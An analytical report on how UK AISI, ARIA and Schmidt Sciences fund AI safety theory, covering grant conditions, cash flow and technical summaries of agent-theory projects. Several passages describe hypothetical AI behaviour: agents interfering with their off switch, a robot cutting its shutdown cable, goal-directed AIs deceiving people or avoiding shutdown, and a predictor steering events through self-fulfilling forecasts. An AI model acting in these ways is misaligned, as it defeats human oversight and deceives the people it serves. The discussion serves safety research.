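UK AISI requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant. Most PhD students don't have one, so they can usually take part only as collaborators. Independent researchers can apply, but UK AISI expects to pair them with an organisation that receives and manages the money. ARIA can give grants directly to individuals. In its theory call, ARIA also offered to support early-career project leads and to pay for more than 80 per cent of a senior academic's time so they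 could concentrate on the project.

Schmidt Sciences pays only organisations that count as public charities under American law, or their foreign equivalents. Institutions without that status can apply but must obtain it by the final stage of selection. Checking a foreign university's status can take up to 90 days, and Schmidt Sciences covers the cost.

ARIA asked theorists outside the UK how their work would help the programme in Britain, and compared each of their proposals with the best British alternative. A team that planned to set up in the UK and do most of its research there counted as British. ARIA still funded project leads in Tallinn and Pisa.

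Moving to a new job is much riskier for researchers funded by the Alignment Project than for those funded by ARIA. The Alignment Project's agreement is between UK AISI and the university, and it ends if the researcher leaves. Under ARIA's contract, the institution has 60 days to propose a successor or agree to transfer the grant, though ARIA can refuse either. The difference matters most to postdoctoral researchers, who move often.

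Short grants also make hiring difficult. UK AISI wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing. At a webinar in August 2025, an applicant objected that this left no time to recruit, and that any delay would shorten the project. UK AISI replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timetables, and that it would consider later start dates.

Applicants to Schmidt Sciences similarly worried that its yearly gifts might limit them to offering postdocs one-year contracts. Schmidt Sciences can pay several years of a postdoc's salary in advance, but only where a university or the law requires it, as in France.

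### Ownership, openness and overheads

ARIA required its theorists to publish written work under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, and to release software under two common open-source licences, MIT and Apache 2. It required both software licences because that makes the code compatible with more of the licences other projects use. Theorists could patent a result only if they also made a "non-aggression pledge", a promise not to use the patent against others. ARIA wanted software teams to be able to build on the theory freely and hoped for users in fields as distant as climate modelling and insurance.

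These rules change little for most mathematicians, who would have published their theorems anyway. The standard contract also requires 30 days' notice before publication where practicable, and never less than 48 hours, so that ARIA can discuss filing a patent. That makes sense for a new material or device, but it mostly delays publication of a theorem that its author has to license openly.

Alignment Project grantees also own their results, but they give the funder a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others. The licence is not exclusive, so researchers can still publish their work or license it to someone else. The backer and the type of project determine whether a paper needs approval before publication, and UK AISI advised applicants to ask before releasing results. Three of the backers are AI developers, so a theorist would be wise to settle the approval terms before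 signing.

Funders in a single call can also differ on openness. In the 2026 multi-agent call, Google.org requires grantees to license code under Apache 2.0 within three months of creating it, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions*. Applicants who object can still get money from Schmidt Sciences, ARIA or the foundation.

The funders differ most on overheads, the shared costs of running an institution. ARIA (2024) explains that it pays universities' full costs partly because some can subsidise research from other income much more easily than others. It also expects its projects to conflict with universities' usual pace and incentives, and doesn't want cost to give universities another reason to refuse them.

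Schmidt Sciences limits overheads to 10 per cent of the whole award, so a $1 million award can include $900,000 of direct costs and $100,000 of overheads. A university whose real overheads were 40 per cent of direct costs would spend $360,000 on them and have to find the other $260,000 itself.

Schmidt Sciences prefers gifts to grants because a gift needs only a simple letter, involves less reporting, and is easier to adapt when circumstances change. It reports that earlier grantees have used its flexible funds for students, postdocs, software engineers, computing, and visits between institutions.

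ARIA's paperwork is heavier. Besides the quarterly reports and the peer survey, the standard contract requires an independent accountant or auditor to certify the spending each year, and the grantee must keep records for seven years. ARIA (2026) lists its responsibility to taxpayers as its first priority when deciding which costs to cover. A university's finance office can handle this work, but a very small organisation has to do it alone and also find the money to operate until the funder pays.

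### How much cash a two-person non-profit needs

Suppose two researchers run a small non-profit. Each costs £6,000 a month including employer's taxes and pension, and together they spend £1,000 a month on travel and computing. Rent, insurance and bookkeeping come to £2,400.

12,000 + 1,000 + 2,400 = £15,400 a month

The overheads are exactly 20 per cent of labour costs, so UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* allows applicants to claim them in full without further calculations. A six-month grant would be worth £92,400.

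They still have to spend the money first. If they submit a claim at the end of each month and UK AISI pays it a month later, they will have spent £30,800 by the end of the second month and received nothing. The payment for the first month then arrives, but the third month's spending brings the shortfall back to £30,800. They therefore need at least that much cash, a third of the grant, before they begin.

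Now suppose they miss the milestone for the third month and reach it a month late. UK AISI makes payment "subject to submission of milestone-based reporting", so a report that explains the delay might be enough to release the money. If it isn't, the payment due at the end of month four arrives at the end of month five. By then they have paid for months three, four and five themselves:

3 × 15,400 = £46,200

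One missed milestone has raised the cash they need by half. If they had started with £35,000, they would have only £4,200 left at the start of month five, too little to pay that month's salaries. This could happen even if the project were going well apart from one slow proof.

They can't build this reserve from the grant, because UK AISI doesn't cover contingency costs. It allows one advance payment in exceptional cases, but how much that helps depends on when UK AISI recovers the money. If the advance replaces the first month's claim, they still need £30,800 by the end of month three. If they keep it until the final month, they need only £15,400 throughout. A larger host organisation could also cover the costs until the claims are paid, which is a reason for independent researchers to accept UK AISI's offer to find them one.

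ARIA's quarterly payments require an even larger reserve. With the same one-month wait, the first payment comes at the end of month four, when the non-profit has already spent

4 × 15,400 = £61,600

ARIA doesn't tie payments to milestones, though, so a late proof wouldn't by itself delay a payment. Its flat rate for overheads is also slightly more generous and would pay £3,050 a month, while the non-profit spends £2,400. ARIA can agree to monthly payments only in exceptional circumstances.

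The researchers could borrow the money. Once the payments settled into a pattern, they would owe about £38,500 on average, which at 10 per cent interest would cost roughly £320 a month. Under the standard contract, grantees need ARIA's consent before borrowing in connection with the grant, and ARIA's current rules don't allow them to claim the interest.

A yearly gift from Schmidt Sciences would remove the problem if the money arrived at the start of the year. But with direct costs of £13,000 a month, overheads would be limited to £1,444 a month, leaving the non-profit about £11,500 a year short. It would also have to plan for the second year's gift not coming.

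| Arrangement | Cash the non-profit needs |
|---|---|
| Alignment Project, every payment on time | £30,800 |
| Alignment Project, one payment a month late | £46,200 |
| ARIA, paying quarterly | £61,600 |
| Schmidt Sciences, if it pays at the start of the year | None for the delay, but about £11,500 a year for overheads |

A university can usually cover sums like these until it is reimbursed, so payment in arrears mostly affects small or newly founded organisations. Neither British funder will pay the costs of setting up a new organisation.

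### When the problem turns out to be badly posed

Theorists also run into trouble that has nothing to do with cash. Suppose one of them has a grant to find useful agents that never interfere with their off switch, and defines non-interference as follows. For every state s and action a,

P(someone presses the button | s, a) = P(someone presses the button | s, the agent does nothing)

After four months, the theorist realises that almost everything a useful agent does changes this probability a little. If the agent brings the operator coffee, the operator may look away from the screen, and the chance of a press might fall from 0.500 to 0.499. The definition therefore rules out bringing coffee as well as sabotage, and practically the only agent that satisfies it is one that does nothing. The theorist now has to find a new definition, which is a different and probably harder problem.

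The theorist might have caught this earlier under ARIA's requirement for criteria that a proof assistant could encode. The definition alone would have passed, because it is sound mathematics. But ARIA wanted more than one criterion. If the theorist had added the criterion that at least one agent doing useful work must satisfy the definition, they would probably have tried simple examples in the first week.

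ARIA also expected some theorists to discover that their original problem wasn't "quite right". Anyone who wanted to change direction had to discuss it with the Programme Director, and probably with other grantees. The contract is stricter, requiring ARIA's written agreement before any change to the project. Grantees also may not unreasonably refuse a change that ARIA requests.

The director might well approve the new question if other teams needed a definition of interference for their models. If they didn't, the director could steer the theorist towards something more useful to the programme. ARIA would keep paying in the meantime, because it covers the theorist's costs whether or not the work produces a theorem.

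Four months is an awkward point for this to happen, though. A theory project that began in September 2024 would have reached it in January 2025, and ARIA planned to decide on the second phase in March. Existing grantees then had to submit a new proposal and compete with new applicants. The theorist would have had only about two months of work on the new question to show. The peer survey might not have helped, since nobody could have been using the new definition yet.

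If the two sides couldn't agree on a new direction, either could end the grant with 60 days' notice. Under the 2023 contract, ARIA didn't have to pay the costs of ending anyone's employment. Under its *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2024), if ARIA ends a grant this way, it pays costs that the grantee can't avoid, up to the value of the grant. ARIA introduced that version on 30 October 2024, about eight weeks after it had planned to sign the first theory grants, so the better terms may have applied only to grantees who continued into the second phase.

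Under the Alignment Project, the theorist would get scientific help sooner. Grantees typically have a monthly call with their Research Sponsor, who could suggest a better definition or know someone who has tried one. But if the UK AISI grant lasts six months, only two remain, and the milestones still describe the old theorem.

UK AISI asks grantees to report likely delays, and to say as soon as possible if they can't complete the project. After a formal review, it may stop paying or ask for part of the money back "unless valid reasons are provided". A theorist's discovery that the problem was badly posed ought to count, but the guidance doesn't define "valid reasons".

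The theorist's best chance may be to write up the failure as a paper, since a proof that a natural definition of non-interference excludes every useful agent would be worth publishing. That paper would meet a milestone worded "prove the theorem or show why the definition fails", but not one worded "prove the theorem". Theorists have good reason to ask for the broader wording while a sponsor is helping them write the proposal, because UK AISI says the agreement itself is typically not negotiable.

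A longer, 18-month grant from another backer would make the same discovery much less serious, because the theorist would still have 14 months left, enough time to find a new definition and prove something about it.

Schmidt Sciences would probably give the theorist the most freedom at first, because the theorist would already have the year's money and the annual report wouldn't be due for about eight months. The theorist should also have some idea of how to present the result, having said in the proposal what a failure would teach. But later funding depends on progress towards the proposal's goals. If the goal was to understand when agents accept being switched off, a better definition is clearly progress. If it was to prove one particular theorem, the theorist would do well to call Schmidt Sciences in month four instead of waiting for the report, because two more years of funding might depend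 on it.

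## Agent-theoretic projects and questions that received support

ARIA's grant to Vanessa Kosoy is the clearest example of public funding for agent theory. The project, Learning-Theoretic AI Safety, ran at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER). This charity has also offered a prize for work on Kosoy's wider research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy is seeking a general theory of agents that would let researchers prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least state exactly which assumptions that claim depends on.

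*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from the ideal agent AIXI and lists five problems with it. Nobody can compute what AIXI would do. It does well on average across many possible worlds, but isn't guaranteed to do well in the one it is in. It can value only what it observes. It describes the universe in terms of its own inputs, which makes simple physics look very complicated. Finally, it doesn't help identify which real systems are agents or what their goals are.

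Kosoy thinks any basic question about agency matters for alignment, because an AI with a feature of agency that nobody understands is probably unaligned, and an AI without that feature is probably too weak to protect people from other AIs. This argument assumes that the protecting AI has to be an agent. LawZero, which has an Alignment Project grant, is trying to build a useful AI that isn't an agent.

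### A world too large to model

A learning agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and weighs them against the evidence. As with AIXI, the standard proofs that it will do well assume that the true environment is on the list. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's approach, uses a coin to show what can happen when it isn't. Suppose the agent assumes that the coin has some fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely. It then predicts

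P(next flip is heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

If the coin simply alternates, the prediction settles at one half, which is wrong but usable. But if the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the prediction never settles. After 15 flips the agent has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 6/17, or 0.35, just before 16 heads in a row. By the end of that run, the agent has raised the probability to 0.67, and 32 tails follow. Each mistake lasts twice as long as the one before.

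A longer list of hypotheses would cover this coin, but no list an agent could use would cover the real world. The agent's computer is part of the world, so an exact model would have to contain the agent and everything else.

Other agents cause a similar problem. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy is on a certain list. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it, so a player who uses that strategy makes the other player's assumption false.

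A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that a learner doesn't always have to simulate what it learns about. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every point is linked to every other, or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell which function it has by submitting n points that are all linked to each other. The first function would return n and the second would return 1. Another commenter accepted the example but called such cases contrived, and found it very hard to believe that anyone could write down a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

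### Beliefs with gaps

Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis leave part of the world undescribed. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well what happens when it picks up a cup, but for the people around it the robot may have only a set of possible behaviours. A hypothesis h therefore assigns each action a credal set. The agent rates an action a by its lowest expected reward over the distributions P in that set, and picks the action with the highest rating:

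maximise over a: the minimum, over P in h(a), of the expected reward under P

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the rule with a bet. Omega, an extremely good predictor, has two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks the agent one of them. The agent can answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or it can refuse.

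An ordinary Bayesian agent thinks its own answer has nothing to do with which question it gets. Answering then looks worth

0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.05

so it answers. But Omega knows how the agent would answer each question, and asks one that it would get wrong whenever there is one. The agent would get both right only a quarter of the time, so answering is really worth

0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

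The infra-Bayesian agent's credal set includes every way in which Omega might choose. In the worst case, answering loses 47.5 cents and refusing loses nothing, so the agent refuses. A Bayesian agent could also refuse if it believed that Omega's choice depended on how it was going to answer. But it would then need a hypothesis about how Omega predicts it, and an agent can't have a full model of a predictor that contains a model of that agent.

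An agent that always expects the worst may be too cautious to be useful. If Omega actually chose by tossing a coin, refusing would forgo 5 cents a round. Appel and Kosoy partly address this problem with an agent that learns over many rounds. When several of its hypotheses are true, an agent with low regret earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable of them guarantees. If Omega tosses a coin, then "Omega chooses at random", which guarantees 5 cents a round, and "Omega may choose in any way at all", which guarantees nothing, are both true. A good learner therefore ends up with about 5 cents a round, provided that the first hypothesis is among those it considers.

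### Why the project suited ARIA

ARIA was already interested in credal sets, and it lists imprecise probability, the study of such sets, among the specialisms it brought together for the theory strand. ARIA's world models are also the kind of object that Appel and Kosoy call robust Markov decision processes.

ARIA, however, uses these models in a verifier, which needs a model written in advance, whereas Kosoy's agent has to discover which model is true while it is acting. The work ARIA funded therefore includes mathematics that its verifiers might use, but it also addresses a question about agents that doesn't have to be answered to build those verifiers.

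### What the grant helped to prove

Most of the results concern bandits, a simple kind of repeated choice that gets its name from slot machines. In each round the learner picks an option, called an arm. An adversary picks a distribution from that arm's credal set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Theorists measure success by regret:

regret over T rounds = T × V − expected total reward

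V is the most that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee per round. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average shortfall from V per round shrinks towards zero, or the learner does better than V.

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which predates ARIA's theory grants, introduced this setting and proved a bound on regret for one natural class of hypotheses. The bound grew with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy, with ARIA as one of four funders, improved it so that it grows in proportion to that number.

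They also improved the known bound for robust Markov decision processes, where one choice affects the next, from T^(2/3) growth to √T growth, where T is the number of episodes. Leaving out the other factors, this reduces the bound over a million episodes from 10,000 to 1,000.

Their agent gets the good predictions it needs from a sort of prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that can bet against the market's odds, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a true hypothesis kept disagreeing with the odds, it would eventually win more money than all the bettors have, which is impossible, so the total disagreement has to stay small. An extra bettor profits whenever the market overestimates rewards, which limits the overestimation in the same way.

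Appel and Kosoy also worked out, in broad terms, which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn. This depends on how much reward the agent risks losing while the true hypothesis still looks like a false one. Learning is possible if that risk shrinks fast enough as the remaining difference between the two hypotheses gets smaller, provided that the agent can also predict well enough, but no algorithm can learn them if the risk shrinks too slowly. Appel and Kosoy's own algorithm could require an impractical amount of computation.

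ARIA and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supported *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), which identifies a case of the robust bandit problem that a computer can handle quickly. In this case, the arms form a ball, and so do the outcomes. Each hypothesis fixes some linear relations between the arm and the average outcome and lets an adversary choose the rest. For instance, it might fix the sum of two measurements for each arm but not their difference.

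Their simpler algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible. The region starts small, so the learner begins as an optimist. It picks the arm with the best worst case inside the region, plays that arm n times and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the region, the region grows. This can happen only about log n times, and each time costs at most about n in reward. In the other blocks, random noise costs about 1/√n per round. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the total is

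n + T/√n

which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, n is 10,000 and the regret is of the order of 10,000 as well.

The better algorithm ends a block early, as soon as the outcomes differ enough from its predictions, which reduces the regret to about √T, or 1,000. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found this improvement working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes. They had proved most of the T^(2/3) result and the impossibility results themselves.

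Those impossibility results may matter more than the algorithm. If the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by all the probability distributions over a finite list) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that always works. Slightly more complicated arms or relations also make it NP-hard. The hard part is usually finding the arm with the best guarantee, even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis. An agent that acts for itself has to do this search. In ARIA's gatekeeper design, an AI does the searching and the checker only has to confirm the worst case for one proposal, so the difficulty is to some extent tolerable there.

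Kosoy and Pathak call their paper a small step, which seems right. It covers a learner that is given its reward function and makes choices from a ball, with no lasting consequences. It addresses parts of the first two of the five problems with AIXI. Some early work also examines how infra-Bayesian agents perform. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a worst-case advantage in its title, though one would expect this of agents that optimise for the worst case.

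*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding appeal by Kosoy, lists Kosoy and Alexander Appel as the whole team of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), the group behind this work. It reports that CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. ARIA was one of five funding sources, and an average first-year share of its theory money would have covered about half of that amount. The appeal was for a third researcher's salary, and it raised nothing.

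### What an agent has to remember

Fernando Rosas leads a theory project at the University of Sussex called A Computational Mechanics Approach to World Models via Multi-Scale Compositional Abstractions. Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues began to develop in the 1980s, studies how much of a system's past one needs in order to predict its future. Its central concept is the causal state. Two pasts, a and b, belong to the same causal state if

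P(future | a) = P(future | b)

for every possible future. Take a machine that is either busy or idle in each second. After a busy second it always rests for one, and after an idle second it is equally likely to do either. Over ten seconds it can produce 144 different sequences. For predicting what comes next, though, only the last second matters, so the 144 pasts reduce to two causal states. These states, with the probabilities of moving between them, make up the smallest model that predicts as well as the full record would. (The word "causal" is a little misleading, because the definition is about prediction and doesn't cover what would happen if someone interfered with the machine.)

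Coarse-graining means merging the states of a detailed model to get a simpler one. Suppose a model of a battery has four states, which record whether the battery is cool or hot and which of its two cells is working. If a cool battery has a 10 per cent chance of overheating in the next minute whichever cell is working, and a hot battery's chance of cooling doesn't depend on the cell either, then a two-state model that records only whether the battery is cool or hot predicts the temperature just as well.

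Now suppose the chance of overheating is 2 per cent with one cell and 18 per cent with the other. The two-state model leaves out this difference between the cells, but it can still be sound in ARIA's sense if it gives the chance as a range from 2 to 18 per cent, which is a credal set. An engineer could therefore choose between a larger model with exact probabilities and a smaller one with a worst case, and a theory of abstraction at several scales could help with the choice.

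Applying this to agents requires adding actions. Two pasts are now equivalent, and belong to the same state, if they give the same odds for what the agent will observe under every plan it might follow. Any agent that predicts the results of its actions perfectly, whether an animal or a neural network, has to keep these states apart in its memory. The states describe what an agent knows but don't reveal what it wants, and an agent with a narrow goal may need to remember much less.

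ARIA's project list gives only the project's title, leader and host, and the title concerns world models. On that evidence, the project fails the strict test for agent theory, but there is a good case that it passes the wide one, because a method for finding the smallest adequate world model can also be used to describe what an agent knows.

### Certifying one agent at a time

Alessandro Abate's Oxford project, "SAINT: Safe AI ageNTs – Formal certification of AI agents in the world", is a borderline case of agent-theoretic work despite its title, because a certificate normally covers one agent in one model.

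Suppose engineers show that a warehouse robot has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance, at each step, of cutting the cable to its off switch. Over a task of 100 steps, the risk is at most

100 × 0.0001 = 1 per cent

That guarantee about accepting shutdown is useful, and getting it didn't require studying the robot's preferences. But the engineers have to certify the robot again when they retrain it. A theorem about every agent with a certain kind of preferences would still apply after retraining if the preferences hadn't changed, although somebody would have to check that they hadn't.

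SAINT probably fails the strict test, since its title suggests that the goal is certification. It would pass the wide test if the team has to produce a formal account of what an AI agent is and how it fits into its surroundings, as the words "in the world" might suggest.

### What UK AISI asked about agents

Kosoy's work also appears throughout the learning-theory section of the Alignment Project's agenda, where UK AISI put most of its questions about agents. In the part headed "Inner Alignment and Agent Foundations", UK AISI argues that without a theory of what an agent should believe, want and do, "we are left with ad-hoc patches" that may fail once a system rewrites its own decision rules.

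One question is what can be guaranteed about agents that could run on the hardware developers actually use. Such agents have to cope with the large number of states the world can be in. If a house has 20 appliances with ten settings each, they have 10^20 possible combined states, too many to plan over one by one. But if the appliances don't affect one another, 20 short tables describe them all, and a robot can plan for each appliance in turn. UK AISI wants a language for hypotheses that uses structure like this and favours simple hypotheses. It also wants the time needed to find the best plan to grow no faster than a power of the length of the description.

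UK AISI cites two of Kosoy's candidates. One, compositional polytope-MDPs, builds a large model from parts that don't interact and processes that run at different speeds. The best plan in such a model is quick to compute, but Kosoy lists proofs about learning in it as future work. The other, string machines, puts together simple computers using string diagrams like those in ARIA's theory strand. Kosoy and Pathak's fast learner is a modest example of what UK AISI was asking for, though ARIA helped fund it and it has no preference for simple hypotheses.

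Another question concerns agents with an internal channel for computation. UK AISI asks it because AI systems already run code and call other models while they work. Kosoy studies much the same thing under the name of metacognitive agents, which can run programs and learn from the results just as they learn from the outside world.

Suppose an agent has to cross one of two bridges and knows that one of them will collapse. It has all the engineering data but hasn't done the calculation, so for now it gives each bridge even odds. Crossing safely is worth 10 and a collapse costs 100. If it just picks a bridge, its expected result is

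0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45

If it can spend 1 on running a program that is right 99 per cent of the time, the result is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 − 1 = 7.9

Ordinary probability theory does not model this choice, because it treats everything that follows from the data as already known. Running the program also does no lasting damage if the answer is wrong, so computation is a fairly safe way to learn about a dangerous world.

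UK AISI asks for a procedure that learns how the channel works from few queries. Learning simple state machines is a promising precedent. Suppose a hidden program accepts a string of 0s and 1s if it contains an even number of 1s. A learner guesses that the program accepts everything, and gets the string 1 as a counterexample. A few more runs show that the program accepts 11 and that 0s make no difference. The learner now has a two-state machine that is right for every string. For machines of this kind, the number of queries grows only as a power of the number of states. In practice the learner also needs a source of counterexamples, which Kosoy suggests it could get by testing its guess on samples.

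The agenda also covers traps, which are mistakes that an agent can't undo. Suppose there are two levers. In one possible world, the left lever brings permanent reward and the right one brings permanent ruin, and in the other world it is the reverse. Whatever rule the agent follows, it has at least an even chance of ruin in one of the two worlds, so its regret there grows in proportion to time. UK AISI nevertheless asks for regret that grows more slowly than time in worlds with traps, even when the true world isn't among the agent's hypotheses. The lever example shows that this is impossible in the usual sense, so an answer has to add an assumption or change the standard of comparison. One of Kosoy's ideas is to start with actions that people know are safe, let the agent discover further safe actions from those, and compare it only with the best plan it could have found that way.

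UK AISI suggests password games as a test. A password of 20 random bits contains very little information, but guessing it takes about 524,000 attempts on average. A theory that implies fast learning whenever the world has a short description would therefore be false, even for worlds without traps.

Another question concerns rewards that depend on things the agent can't see. People care whether a patient is well, but a medical AI may see only a monitor. If "healthy patients" and "healthy readings" both fit everything it could ever observe, it can't learn from any amount of data which one people meant. UK AISI asks when the data are enough to determine the reward, and whether an agent could otherwise work with upper and lower limits on it. Suppose switching off an alarm is worth between −1,000 and 9, and calling a nurse between 2 and 6. An agent that chooses the action with the highest lower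 limit calls the nurse, following the same worst-case rule as an infra-Bayesian agent.

### Which questions won grants

Among the Alignment Project's grants, Benjamin Van Roy's A Mathematical Model of Misalignment most closely matches these questions. Stanford MS&E describes the model as general. UK AISI had asked under what conditions a learning system forms its own objectives, and a general model of how training goes wrong would answer at least part of that question. The project therefore plausibly passes the strict test, though its case would be weaker if the model turned out to depend on the details of how developers train language models.

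John Duchi's project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, (Mis)aligned Preferences, is closer to the question about hidden rewards. But it is mainly about the data needed to learn people's preferences, so it fits the wide sense better. Zhijing Jin's project on safety guarantees for groups of AI agents may overlap with another agenda item, whether agents that learn from playing one another settle into stable behaviour.

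The ten public descriptions of Alignment Project grants don't mention an internal channel for computation or a language for fast planning. These are among the questions closest to Kosoy's work and among the most specialised. One of the other 50 grants might cover them.

### A predictor without goals

LawZero's grant is for Scientist AI, a system its developers want to make safe by giving it no goals. An AI with goals may have a reason to deceive people or avoid being switched off. A system that only estimates what is true has no such reason, because it has no preferences about the state of the world. People could still use its answers, for example by asking whether another AI's plan is likely to cause harm.

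According to UK AISI, one component of Scientist AI proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. The system also tracks where its data come from and how far to trust them. For example, it might learn that a company called its bridge safe without concluding that the bridge is safe.

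The theory behind such a predictor is mostly about uncertainty. In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio proposed basing safety guarantees on Bayesian posteriors, the probabilities that competing theories have once the evidence is in. Suppose one theory has a probability of 95 per cent and puts a plan's risk of serious harm at 0.1 per cent, while a rival with the other 5 per cent puts it at 40 per cent. The overall risk is

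0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.021

or 2.1 per cent. With a limit of 1 per cent, a guardrail should reject the plan, though it would have passed if the system had consulted only its favourite theory.

This average can be badly misleading if the true theory isn't among those the system considers, which is the problem that led Kosoy to credal sets. A guardrail that used the worst case would put the risk at 40 per cent. It would be safer but would also reject many harmless plans, since nearly every plan goes wrong under some theory. The choice between the average and the worst case is the sharpest difference between Bengio's and Kosoy's approaches, but both need a good list of theories.

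A common objection is that a predictor can still be used to build an agent. Anyone can write a short program that queries the predictor for the action most likely to make money, carries out that action and repeats. The combination is an agent, and a capable one if the predictions are good. Defenders can reply that its goal is at least visible and written by a person who can change it, and that a second copy of the predictor could check every action for harm. That works for careful users, but someone who wanted a dangerous agent would leave out the check, so safety also depends on who has access to the predictor.

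Agency might also come back through training. Suppose people read the system's forecasts about a shaky bank. If it announces a 95 per cent chance of collapse, depositors panic and the chance really is 95 per cent. If it announces 30 per cent, they stay calmer and the chance is 30 per cent. Both forecasts are honest. But if training penalises the squared error, the average penalties are

0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475
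0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

so training favours the forecast that breaks the bank. A system that learned this lesson would in effect be steering the world towards events that are easy to predict.

The reply is to train the predictor only on past events, which no forecast can affect, and to ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer. There is then only one correct forecast for the bank, and the system gains nothing by causing a panic. This removes the reward for steering, but it doesn't prove that a large network won't develop goals for some other reason. LawZero would need a theory of training to rule that out, perhaps one like Van Roy's. It also needs a way to measure agency if it is to train a checker to have as little agency as possible. If goals are only descriptions that fit a system well, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues, the best available measure may be how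 much assuming that the checker has a goal helps to predict its answers.

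## How large the agent-theoretic share is, and what explains it

Of the 22 projects in ARIA's theory strand, only Kosoy's is agent-theoretic in the strict sense. The papers that credit ARIA's funding confirm this, since their theorems are about learners in general and not about any particular AI system. The wide sense adds two more projects, Rosas's on small world models and Abate's SAINT. SAINT is the least certain of the three, because it counts only if the team has to define an AI agent as well as certify particular ones.

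### Borderline projects

Four other projects on ARIA's list come close but, judged by their titles, fail both tests. Nobuko Yoshida's project specifies protocols for "distributed autonomous processes", which could be agents, but a protocol sets rules for messages and works for any programs that exchange them. David Jaz Myers and Matteo Capucci each lead a project on a general theory of systems. The systems in their joint paper are machines with states, inputs and outputs, a description that fits a battery as well as an agent. David Corfield's "Philosophical Applied Category Theory" might or might not cover agency. Including all four would bring the wide count to seven of 22.

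By September 2026 ARIA had marked Kosoy's project as closed, so none of the 15 theory projects still running was agent-theoretic in the strict sense. Two were in the wide sense.

For the Alignment Project, descriptions from UK AISI, CIFAR and the winners' universities cover ten of the 60 grants. Van Roy's grant passes the strict test if its model of misalignment is as general as Stanford MS&E says. Duchi's work on preferences, Jin's on groups of agents, and Bergemann and Morris's on incentives pass only the wide test. The economists' work is a close call because they mostly treat an AI as they would anyone else, as a party with preferences that responds to incentives, but an agent whose memory somebody else controls needs a new formal description. LawZero's Scientist AI fails both tests because it is a system and the count includes only theory, even though its developers care a great deal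 about agency.

Thirteen of the 47 project titles that Schmidt Sciences lists contain "agent" or a variant of the word, but none of those projects passes the strict test. Most are about agents built on language models, such as those that operate a computer. "Safety in RL-Enabled Goal-Directed Agents" (RL is reinforcement learning) seems the closest to passing, judging by its title, but it won its grant in the inference-time compute round, whose rules excluded broad alignment theory, so its main question is probably about how current models reason. "Multi-Agent AI Safety via Dynamic Games" is in the wide count because a dynamic game is a formal description of agents that affect one another.

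### What the projects cost

| | Projects sorted | Strict | Wide | Strict, estimated | Wide, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA theory strand | 22 of 22 | 1 | 3 | £159,000 | £731,000 |
| Alignment Project | 10 of 60 | 1 | 4 | £450,000 | £1,440,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences, first two rounds | 47 of 47 | 0 | 1 | £0 | £280,000 |

Jin's project is the only one in the table with an individually published grant amount, C$165,000 (roughly £90,000). Caliskan's $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences is also public, but that project, a study of motivated reasoning in language models, fails both tests. The other amounts are averages. For ARIA, the estimate divides the £3.5 million for the first year equally among 22 projects, and the £1.9 million for the second phase equally among the 15 that stayed active. For the Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences, it uses the mean grant.

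On these assumptions, Kosoy's grant was about 0.3 per cent of Safeguarded AI's £59 million and 2.9 per cent of the money planned for theory. The equal split could be wrong, but the grant's share would probably still be small. Kosoy's group, CORAL, reported spending about $400,000 (£300,000) in a year, with ARIA as one of five funders. Even if ARIA had paid for all of it, the grant would have been 0.5 per cent of the programme's budget.

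The Alignment Project estimate is much less certain. UK AISI gave grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, so Van Roy's could be anything from 0.2 to 3.7 per cent of the fund. The 50 grants outside the count are a larger source of uncertainty. If the ten counted grants were a random sample of the 60, finding one strict project among them would be consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with anything from one to 25 strict projects in the whole fund. They aren't a random sample, so that range is only a rough guide.

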